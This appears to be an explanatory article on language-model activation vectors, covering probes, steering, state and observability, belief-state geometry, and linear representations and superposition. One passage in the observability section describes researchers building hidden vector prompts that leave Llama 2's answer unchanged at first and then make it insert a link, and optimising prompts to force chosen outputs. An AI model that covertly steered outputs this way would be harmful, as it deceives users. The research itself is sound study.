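# Neural network activations as state vectors: describing and controlling model behaviour

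## What are activation vectors, and how can they be read and changed?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps, mostly multiplication and addition. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, which then stay the same for every input. The results of the intermediate steps, called activations, depend on the input. An activation vector is a list of activations from one place in the network. It is called a vector because a list of n numbers can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, where lengths and angles can be measured. Each such vector has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and 4,096 in some of Meta's Llama models.

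Researchers read activation vectors to learn what a model represents at a given point in its computation, and change them while the model runs to alter its behaviour. They can do both without retraining the model, but they need access to its internals, which people who can only send text to a company's server do not have.

### From a prompt to the next token

Most language models today are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" can show how one works. It comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which reports experiments on the company's Claude models.

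A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word in the prompt is one token, the prompt has 11 positions. A lookup table supplies a vector for each token. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes a design in which the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Here h(0,t) is the resulting vector at position t, and h(k,t) is the vector at that position after layer k. The vector h(0,11) holds little beyond the identity of the word "is", but the model has to produce "8" from the vector at that position after the last layer.

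Each layer changes the vectors in two steps. First, attention moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position, all shorter vectors. The better the query at "is" matches the key at "webs", the more of the value from "webs" the head passes to "is". A head at position t uses only positions 1 to t (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so "is" cannot affect the earlier "webs". Second, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and reduces the result to the original size.

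In the notation above, the equations that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for one layer come to this:

h′(k,t) = h(k−1,t) + attention update, computed from h(k−1,1) to h(k−1,t)

h(k,t) = h′(k,t) + MLP update, computed from h′(k,t)

Real models also rescale the vectors before each step, which the equations leave out. The plus signs in the equations show that a layer adds to its input rather than replacing it, which is why, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), people speak of a "residual stream". At any depth, the vector is the starting vector plus every update so far. Researchers can therefore add a vector of their own to the stream, just as a layer does, and the later layers will process it along with everything else. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes two routes for information in such a model. Information can move up through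 the layers at one position, along the residual stream, or across positions within a layer, through attention.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at position 11 by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. If the vocabulary held only "8", "6" and "4", with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token, adds it to the prompt at position 12, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

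### The arithmetic of vectors

The rest of the subject relies on vector operations that work the same way in 2 dimensions as in 4,096. The vector h = (3,4) has a norm, or length, of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so the dot product of (3,4) and (2,1) is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10.

A direction is a vector of norm 1, and the projection of h on a direction is their dot product. The projection of h on v = (1,0) is 3. Its projection on (0.6, 0.8) is 5, the full length of h, because h points in that direction. Its projection on (0.8, −0.6) is 0 because h is perpendicular to that direction. Researchers often use a projection to measure how strongly a concept is present, which assumes that networks represent concepts as directions (the linear representation hypothesis).

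Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both vectors' norms, so it ignores length. For h and v it is 3/5, or 0.6. The vector (30,40) has the same cosine similarity with v, although its projection onto v is ten times as large as h's.

A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. In three dimensions, (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) generate the plane of all vectors (a,b,0). The part of (3,4,2) that lies in this plane is (3,4,0), and the remainder is (0,0,2).

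Covariance measures whether two coordinates rise and fall together across a collection of vectors, by averaging the product of their deviations from their means. It is 1 for the pair of vectors (1,1) and (−1,−1), and −1 for the pair (1,−1) and (−1,1). Covariance also helps in judging whether a projection is large. A projection of 3 is unusually large along a direction where activations normally stay between −1 and 1, but not along one where they range over hundreds.

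The Jacobian is a table of slopes, one for each pair of input and output coordinates, that describes how small changes in one vector change a later one. For the function that turns (x,y) into (x², xy), the Jacobian at (3,4) has the rows (6,0) and (4,3). It predicts that raising x by 0.01 will raise the two outputs by about 0.06 and 0.04, and the true increases are 0.0601 and 0.04. The prediction is less accurate for bigger steps. Raising x by 1 raises the first output by 7, compared with a predicted 6. In a transformer whose last layer is K, the Jacobian of h(K,t′) with respect to h(k,t) gives the first-order effect of changing the vector at layer k and position t on the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one.

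### Reading and writing

Reading means computing something from h(k,t) without changing the run. The simplest case is a projection. The most common tool is the probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict some property from activation vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers, because they measure a network without influencing it. Alain and Bengio put probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each one to predict the class of the picture. The error fell almost monotonically, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last of the 16 blocks they measured. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, so the error falls because the information becomes easier for a linear function to extract.

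Anyone reading a transformer's activations also has to choose a layer and a token position. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses the final token of the prompt, on the grounds that its vector has gathered context from all the earlier tokens. Many other studies also use the final token.

The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer of the spider prompt, but Anthropic's researchers found it partway through the layers. Their method, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains in full, averages the Jacobian described above over a thousand prompts, then applies the averaged matrix and the unembedding matrix to a mid-layer vector. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the vector tends to make the model produce across many contexts. Finding "spider" this way suggests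 that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs, but it is only correlational evidence.

A toy example shows why. Suppose that the vectors at some layer have two coordinates that always agree, (1,1) for favourable reviews and (−1,−1) for hostile ones, and that the next layer uses only the second. A probe on the first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly. Yet adding (2,0) to (−1,−1) gives (1,−1), and the output stays negative. Adding (0,2) gives (−1,1), and the output becomes positive. Real networks can also contain information that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the property, as when it predicts a word's part of speech from how common the word is. A probe can even read a property from a network that has learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network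 for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error dropped from 8% to 2% as the digits passed through its random layers.

Writing means changing h(k,t), for instance to h(k,t) + αv for some direction v and strength α, and then running the remaining layers. The change affects later layers at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. Earlier layers and earlier positions stay the same. Since the prompt and weights are also the same in both runs, any difference in the output probabilities must come from the edit, which makes writing a controlled test of causation. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6" instead of "8". In another trial, they asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. They read "soccer" from its activations, and after they swapped in an equally strong "rugby" pattern, Claude answered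 "rugby". The swap would not have changed the answer if the pattern had merely recorded a choice fixed elsewhere in the network.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of test that involve editing activations. Stimulating or suppressing a pattern tests whether it has an effect. Removing it and looking for a loss of performance tests whether it is necessary. Removing the concept completely and then restoring only the identified pattern tests whether that pattern is sufficient. A null result from removal is hard to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the same information or reach the output by another path. When stimulation does have an effect, it may have worked through a path that the model does not ordinarily use. Even so, Zou and colleagues argue that a reading method deserves more trust if it also allows effective control,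 because the evidence is then causal, though they warn that what works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it.

### Where the methods came from

The idea that a network's internal numbers have a useful geometry is older than transformers. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman plotted the path that a small network's hidden vector followed as the network processed a sentence word by word. The idea became famous through word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reported that the vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", is closest to "Queen". *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) examined faults in the standard test for such analogies. It tested separately whether the offsets between any country and any capital point roughly the same way, and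 whether the offsets between correctly matched pairs, such as France and Paris, are more regular than that. Several popular embeddings did encode such regularities, even by these stricter measures. By 2016 people working on image generators were adding "smile" vectors to faces, and probes were becoming a standard tool for reading language models. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a trained probe to change a language model's behaviour.

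Steering a whole sentence came next. Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, worked with recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state forward from word to word. For each target sentence, they used numerical optimisation to search for a single vector that would make the frozen network reproduce the sentence when added to the state at every step. With 4,096 numbers per vector, their largest model got at least 99% of the tokens right. This accuracy partly reflects how much a vector can store. Subramani (2026), in the retrospective *Harnessing the Latent Space*, notes that the method could also store random strings of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, applied the method to GPT-2 and coined the term "steering vector". Adding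 a vector in the middle of the 12 layers, at the first time step only, recovered the target sentences nearly perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Adding it at every step to the input embeddings scored 34, and just before the unembedding 7. They also subtracted the average steering vector of positive restaurant reviews from that of negative ones. Adding this difference to the vector for a positive sentence gave early evidence that results depend heavily on the strength used. Twice the difference turned "the taste is excellent!" into "the taste is unpleasant.", while one and a half times the difference made the model get stuck repeating the word "bitter".

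These vectors still needed an optimisation run for every sentence. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) removed that step. Its method, Activation Addition, runs the model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, scales the difference, and adds it to the residual stream while the model processes a new prompt. GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unmodified, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when the "Love" vector was added. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it. Later that year, Zou and colleagues gave reading and control a common name, representation engineering, and argued for studying patterns across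 populations of neurons before individual neurons and their connections. They derived their directions from sets of examples, typically between 5 and 128, whereas Turner and colleagues could use a single pair. The field then grew quickly. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 130 papers, over 100 of them from the preceding year.

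## Is an activation vector a complete state of the model?

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to bring a changing system, such as an aircraft or a heated room, to a target and keep it there. Its basic concept is the state, which is the information about the system now that, together with future inputs, determines all later outputs. For a car on a straight road whose only input is the accelerator, position and velocity together are a state. Position alone is not enough, because two cars at the same spot can be moving at different speeds. Once we know the car's position and velocity, knowing how it got there doesn't help us predict its motion.

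Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, survey a growing body of work that treats language models as systems of this kind. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, define such a system formally. It has sets of times, possible states and possible inputs, a transition map that turns the present state and the inputs into a later state, and a readout map that turns the state into an output. Language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it is simplest to treat the probabilities as the output and the chosen token as an input.

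### One vector against the cache

A single residual-stream vector h(k,t) is not a complete state of the model, because the attention heads above layer k also use activations from earlier positions. Suppose that each vector is just one number, and that the next layer adds to the present number the average of that number and one earlier number. If the present number is 5 and the earlier one is 2, the result is 5 + 3.5 = 8.5. If the earlier one is 8, the result is 11.5, so the present vector alone does not determine the output. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) includes this dependence in its notation, where each activation is a function of the activations at all earlier positions and the current token.

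The vector after the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token, but attention at later positions never uses it, because each layer's attention takes its input from the layer below. The vector affects the rest of the text only through the token the model outputs.

The full token sequence passes the test, since anyone with the weights can run the model on it and recompute every activation. The key-value cache combined with the current token also passes. The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them at every step. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. After 1,000 tokens the cache holds 2 × 32 × 1,000 × 1,024 numbers, or about 65.5 million. One residual-stream vector holds 4,096, which is 16,000 times fewer.

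| Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 tokens | Contents | Size, at 16 bits per activation | Is it a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector | 4,096 numbers | 8 kilobytes | No |
| Token sequence | 1,000 tokens | 2 kilobytes | Yes, if nobody has edited the activations |
| Key-value cache and current token | 65.5 million numbers | 131 megabytes | Yes |

The token sequence can be so small because, in an ordinary run, the model can recompute everything in the cache from the text. But if someone steers the model by adding a vector at position 5 in a middle layer, the altered keys and values stay in the cache and keep affecting later tokens after the steering stops. The cache still determines what the model will do next, even though the text alone no longer does.

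### Can the last vector identify the whole prompt?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this, because it proves that different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no two with the same vector. The closest pair in the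 last layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.62 apart.

Someone with the exact vector, the weights and unlimited time could therefore try every possible prompt until one produced that vector, and then predict everything the model would do. In this informational sense, the last vector of an unedited run contains a full state. But the network computes later tokens from the cache and never decodes the prompt from that vector. The known recovery methods also need more than one vector. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average, using an algorithm that needs the vectors at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until the vector at that position matches, then moves on to the second. The method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the vectors at all positions.

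The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers has at most 2^65,536 possible values. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes about 17 bits to specify. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector.

Mishra and colleagues extended the proof to show that a steered vector almost surely matches no prompt, so decoding the prompt does not help once someone has steered the model. Prompts can produce only a countable set of points in activation space, and steering almost always moves the vector outside that set. Even if someone designs a steering vector to force a match at one position, the match fails at the next. The theorem rules out only prompts that produce identical activations. A prompt might still lead to a nearby vector or to the same text,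 so the theorem does not support the researchers' broader conclusion that no prompt can reproduce steered behaviour.

### Layer time and token time

An activation vector can be a complete state when time is counted in layers, even if it is not one when time is counted in tokens. In layer time, a single forward pass takes the vector at position t from h(0,t) to h(K,t). If the keys and values from earlier positions are treated as fixed inputs, h(k,t) is a complete state, because it determines the vectors at all later layers and the next-token probabilities. There are few steps (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each uses different weights. Controllers that correct the vector layer by layer work in layer time. When the model processes a whole 1,000-token prompt at once, the state in layer time is the set of vectors at all positions, about 4.1 million numbers.

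Token time advances one step with each new token, and every step uses the same weights. The starting vector at each position comes from the embedding of the new token, not from the final vector at the previous position. A transformer's vectors can be plotted as a path from token to token, but no single vector on the path is enough to produce the next one.

Recurrent networks, by contrast, really do carry a hidden vector from token to token. So do state-space models, a newer family that includes Mamba. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, give the basic equations, which in slightly different notation are:

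s(t) = A s(t−1) + B x(t)

y(t) = C s(t) + D x(t)

Here x is the input, s the hidden state, y the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices. In Mamba, A, B and C depend on the current input. If the state is a single number that starts at zero, with A = 0.5 and B = 1, the inputs 8 and then 0 lead to a state of 4, and so do the inputs 0 and then 4. After either history, the same later inputs produce the same outputs, because the layer retains no information about earlier inputs except s. The full state of a model with many such layers includes the hidden state of every layer.

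The hidden state of such a model stays the same size however long the text is, so the model has to compress the earlier text. A transformer can attend to any earlier position, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that it therefore has no inherent pressure to compress the past into one summary. Experiments are needed to determine whether training leads it to do so anyway.

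### Observability, reachability and controllability

A system is observable if its outputs and known inputs are enough to work out its initial state. A state is reachable from a starting point if some sequence of inputs leads to it. A system is controllable if every state is reachable from every other.

For linear systems with fixed matrices, Mabrok and Zafari give simple tests. A system with N numbers in its state is observable if N of the rows of C, CA, and so on up to CA^(N−1) are independent. It is controllable if N of the columns of B, AB, and so on up to A^(N−1)B are independent. In the car example, let the state be (position, velocity), and let each step add the velocity to the position. An observer who sees only the position has C = (1,0) and CA = (1,1), which are independent, and can find the velocity by subtracting one reading from the next. An observer who sees only the speedometer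 has C = CA = (0,1) and can never work out the position. The accelerator changes the velocity, so B = (0,1) and AB = (1,1). These are also independent, so two well-chosen pushes can produce any combination of position and velocity.

Language models are not linear, but the definitions still apply. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) define the state as a sliding window of the last c tokens. They prove that, for models that choose each token deterministically and feed it back as the next input, an observer can reconstruct the last t tokens of the window after t steps. After c steps, the observer can reconstruct the whole window, because it then contains only tokens the model has produced. The original prompt may still be unknown, unless the observer saw it at the start.

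Their negative theorem is that, for some models that feed back a vector instead of a token, an observer cannot determine either the initial state or the current one from the outputs. The proof constructs an example whose output never changes, whatever state it starts in. The theorem does not show that this holds for every model with vector feedback.

In practice, a hidden system prompt is enough to make an ordinary model unobservable. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B 100 one-token system prompts and compared up to 100 tokens of output. About 35% of the system prompts produced identical text in GPT-2, and about 20% did in Llama 2 7B. With a user prompt optimised to expose the differences, the largest group of system prompts with identical output in GPT-2 shrank to about 1%. The researchers also constructed hidden prompts from vectors instead of words, which left Llama 2 7B's answer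 unchanged at first and then inserted a link.

Bhargava and colleagues studied reachability, treating the growing token sequence as the state and a short prompt placed before it as the control. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of at most 10 tokens that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. For the token that came next in the passage, they succeeded more than 97% of the time in Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. For the model's 75 most likely next tokens, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn evenly from Falcon-7b's whole ranking, including some of the least likely tokens, they succeeded 46% of the time. These figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed prompts that work, and they cover only one token of output.

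The same researchers proved a limit on how far a prompt can control a single attention layer's output. The layer would produce some output from the fixed text alone, and part of that output is perpendicular to the desired one. If this part is longer than kγ at any position, no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output. The number γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of the prompt's vectors. Each additional prompt token raises the threshold, so the limit rules out fewer targets for longer prompts. Together with the proof by Mishra and colleagues, these results mean that prompts can reach a large share of next tokens but almost none of activation space.

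### Belief states in the residual stream

A vector that is not a complete state of the network might still contain all the information from the text so far that matters for predicting the rest. The best evidence comes from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, in which Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. These are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal predictor of such a process keeps a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

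In one of their examples, a process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with a probability of 1/3 for each place in the cycle. If the first token is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the second is half as likely. The observer now assigns a probability of 2/3 to the next token being the random bit and 1/3 to it being the fixed 0. If another 1 follows, it must have been the random bit, so the next token will be 0. In general, the observer multiplies the list of probabilities by a matrix for the token just seen, then rescales the result to sum to 1.

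Their main experiment used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal there. The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from its final-layer vectors, of 64 numbers each, to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, including on data left out of the fit. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of vectors and beliefs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not just an artefact of fitting the map.

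Mess3 has a weakness as a test, however. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that its beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent. A network that represented only next-token probabilities would therefore produce the same fractal. Shai and colleagues had also tried a process that emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities but different longer futures. The transformer represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). But this geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the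 layers at a position, so a single layer's vector was not enough for this harder process.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) extends these findings. It interprets attention as building this geometry by moving information within the space of beliefs, and notes that recurrent networks develop the geometry too. A transformer therefore assembles the summary at each position from earlier positions rather than carrying it along.

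Balcells and colleagues moved from toy networks to six open language models of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They prompted the models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. They then replaced the entire activation vector at each of the last ten positions with one computed from a different belief alone. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models' predictions shifted to match the new belief, about as accurately as an unedited model's predictions match the true one. The belief therefore contained almost everything relevant to the next token. For many processes, edits in early layers failed because later layers restored the original prediction. The study leaves open whether the belief information that goes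 beyond the next token affects later predictions, as it would have to in a full state.

The number of dimensions is another obstacle. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states, and expected a belief state for natural language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, found one way a network can use fewer dimensions. They trained transformers on sequences produced by two interacting agents. If each agent has three hidden states and one of them chooses among three actions, a joint belief needs up to 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each agent need 3 + 9 − 2 = 10. The transformers learned separate beliefs, in different subspaces, and linear probes recovered them with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent moved the predictions about 98% of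 the way to the correct new ones, although such edits did not work well for some other processes.

Training can also push a transformer towards keeping such a summary. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains the model so that its hidden vector and the next token are enough to predict the next hidden vector. The aim is a vector as informative about future tokens as the whole history. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* uses a version in which a small extra network makes these predictions during training, and then discards that network. The transformer itself is unchanged and still attends to its cache.

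A single activation vector is an often useful but partial summary of the model's state. In late layers it can contain nearly everything that matters for the next token, but for the tokens after that the model also uses the rest of the cache. If only one vector is changed, the model still attends to the unedited positions before it, which can weaken the effect of the change. Steering in its usual form, as Mishra and colleagues define it, adds the same vector at every position.

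## Are concepts represented as directions?

Projections, linear probes and steering vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions. But researchers use the term for several claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The name became popular through Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their definition concerns features, which are properties of the input, such as being in French or being a question. In a linear representation, each feature i has its own vector a(i), and the activation vector is a weighted sum:

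h = z(1)a(1) + z(2)a(2) + …

Here z(i) is the strength of feature i in the input. If French has the vector (1,0) and questions have (0,1), a French question could give the activation vector (1,1).

Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition combined the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly. Olah breaks linear behaviour down into "composition as addition", meaning that the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors, and "intensity as scaling", meaning that a stronger feature gives a longer vector in the same direction. Olah cares more about linear behaviour, because researchers would have to start again if features did not add and scale. Some features do seem to need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange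 in a circle, but Olah thinks researchers could adapt most existing methods to them.

However, addition alone cannot represent order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the example of a network that reverses lists of numbers. If each number has one vector, the lists 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum, so the network could not distinguish them. Giving every pair of number and position its own unrelated vector would solve this, but whole sentences would require far too many vectors. Zhang and McCoy propose that networks multiply each entry of an item's content vector by each entry of its position vector, then add up the resulting vectors for all the items. For example, the content (1,2) becomes (1,0,2,0) in the position (1,0), and (0,1,0,2) in the position (0,1). They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse lists, then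 replaced the hidden vectors with ones built this way. The networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. For simple sentences in three large language models, the same construction explained over 60% of the variance in the activations. Because the last step is still a sum, these results refine the view that concepts combine by addition.

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind draws a different distinction in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The strong hypothesis is that networks represent all the features they use as directions, and the weak one is that they represent some of them this way. Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported but the strong one speculative, since finding more linear features cannot rule out non-linear ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the circular representation of weekdays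 as one of several counterexamples to the strong hypothesis.

Smith also doubts that a network explicitly represents everything it has learned. A chess-playing network might move its knights correctly through a collection of small mechanisms, without any vector for the rule. This matters for safety because some researchers have suggested listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. That plan would work only if the strong hypothesis is true and people can understand what each feature means. Even if the hypothesis is true, some features might not be understandable, such as a direction for an internal counter that matches nothing in the network's input or output.

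### More features than dimensions

A 4,096-dimensional space can contain at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model handles far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

A simple case of superposition has three features in two dimensions, with vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0), and its projections on the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A network can remove the two negative values, which are interference, with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This leaves the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the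 activation vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features appear at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every projection is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network that compresses its input features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives the network's equation as x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the list of feature strengths, the columns of W are the feature vectors, and b is a list of constants. In networks of suitable size, the columns of W form regular polygons, like the triangle above, when few features are active at once in the training data.

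Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study how many dimensions are needed to store m features when at most k are active at once, each with a strength between −1 and 1. They show that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear probe to read every feature to within a fixed error ε. They give each feature a random direction. In d dimensions, two random directions usually have a dot product of around 1/√d, and the chance of a much larger one falls exponentially as d grows. If every pair's dot product is smaller than ε/k in size, k active features together cause an error of less than ε.

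With the constants from their proof, about 3,600 dimensions are enough for a million features if at most four are active at once and an error of 0.5 is acceptable. With ten active, about 22,700 are enough. These are worst-case guarantees. Interference from different features normally cancels in part, so the typical error for ten active features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions is only about 0.05.

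Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement can do much better. With too few dimensions, some probe must respond to many other features, and enough of these responses will have the same sign to add up to a large error. A non-linear method needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for non-linear reading, but roughly quadruples those needed for linear reading. Elhage and colleagues had treated a linearly represented feature as one that the next layer can easily read. The gap between the two bounds shows that linear readability is a stronger requirement than linear representation.

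The vector that represents a feature can also differ from the probe used to read it. Suppose that "cat" has the vector (1,0) and "happy" has (1,1), 45 degrees apart. A text with a cat strength of 2 and a happy strength of 3 gives 2(1,0) + 3(1,1) = (5,3). The dot product with the cat vector is 5, not the correct cat strength of 2. But the probe (1,−1) gives 5 − 3 = 2, and the probe (0,1) gives the correct happy strength of 3. Each probe only has to be perpendicular to the other feature's vector. Garg and colleagues construct large sets of features whose vectors all point in nearly the same direction and remain readable, though this requires long vectors or long probes. If both have length 1, then as the error approaches zero, each feature's vector and probe converge, and different features become perpendicular.

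Another problem is that the same activations can be split into features in more than one way. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, if the features occur in enough different combinations, any dictionary with even one fewer feature must use twice as many features to describe some input. Larger dictionaries are harder to exclude. In Smith's example, a model has three directions for colours and three for shapes. A method that looks for nine features could assign one to each coloured shape, such as "red circle", and miss that the model represents colour and shape separately.

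### The causal inner product

The best-known mathematical treatment of the hypothesis is by Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch (2024). Veitch says in a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that they first asked whether the hypothesis was true, but soon turned to what it meant. Their paper distinguishes three meanings, which Lee and colleagues summarise. In the subspace sense, the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", share a direction. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept from the activations. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the model's output.

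Their theory starts from the last step of a language model. The score of a token y is the dot product of the final vector h with the token's unembedding vector u(y). After the softmax, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between the two scores:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

The difference between the unembedding vectors is therefore exactly the right probe for whether the model prefers "queen" to "king".

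Ordinary angles between unembedding vectors have no fixed meaning, however, because they can change while the model's output probabilities stay the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) shows this with a change of coordinates. If we replace every u(y) with A(u(y) − u₀), for any invertible matrix A and fixed vector u₀, and multiply h by the inverse of A transposed, every score shifts by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax.

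Park and colleagues wanted to measure angles in a way that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are causally separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The researchers looked for an inner product, a generalised dot product, that makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular.

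Suppose that there are as many separable concepts as dimensions, and that the columns g(1), g(2), … of a matrix G are their directions. Each unembedding vector, measured from the average, is then Gc for some list of coefficients c. Assume that across the vocabulary these coefficients are uncorrelated and, with a suitable choice of lengths for the columns, have variance 1. The covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors is then

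Σ = G Cov(c) Gᵀ = GGᵀ

The causal inner product of two vectors x and y is xᵀΣ⁻¹y. For two concept directions, it is

g(i)ᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹g(j) = (G⁻¹g(i)) · (G⁻¹g(j))

G⁻¹g(i) has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the result is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Separable concepts are therefore perpendicular.

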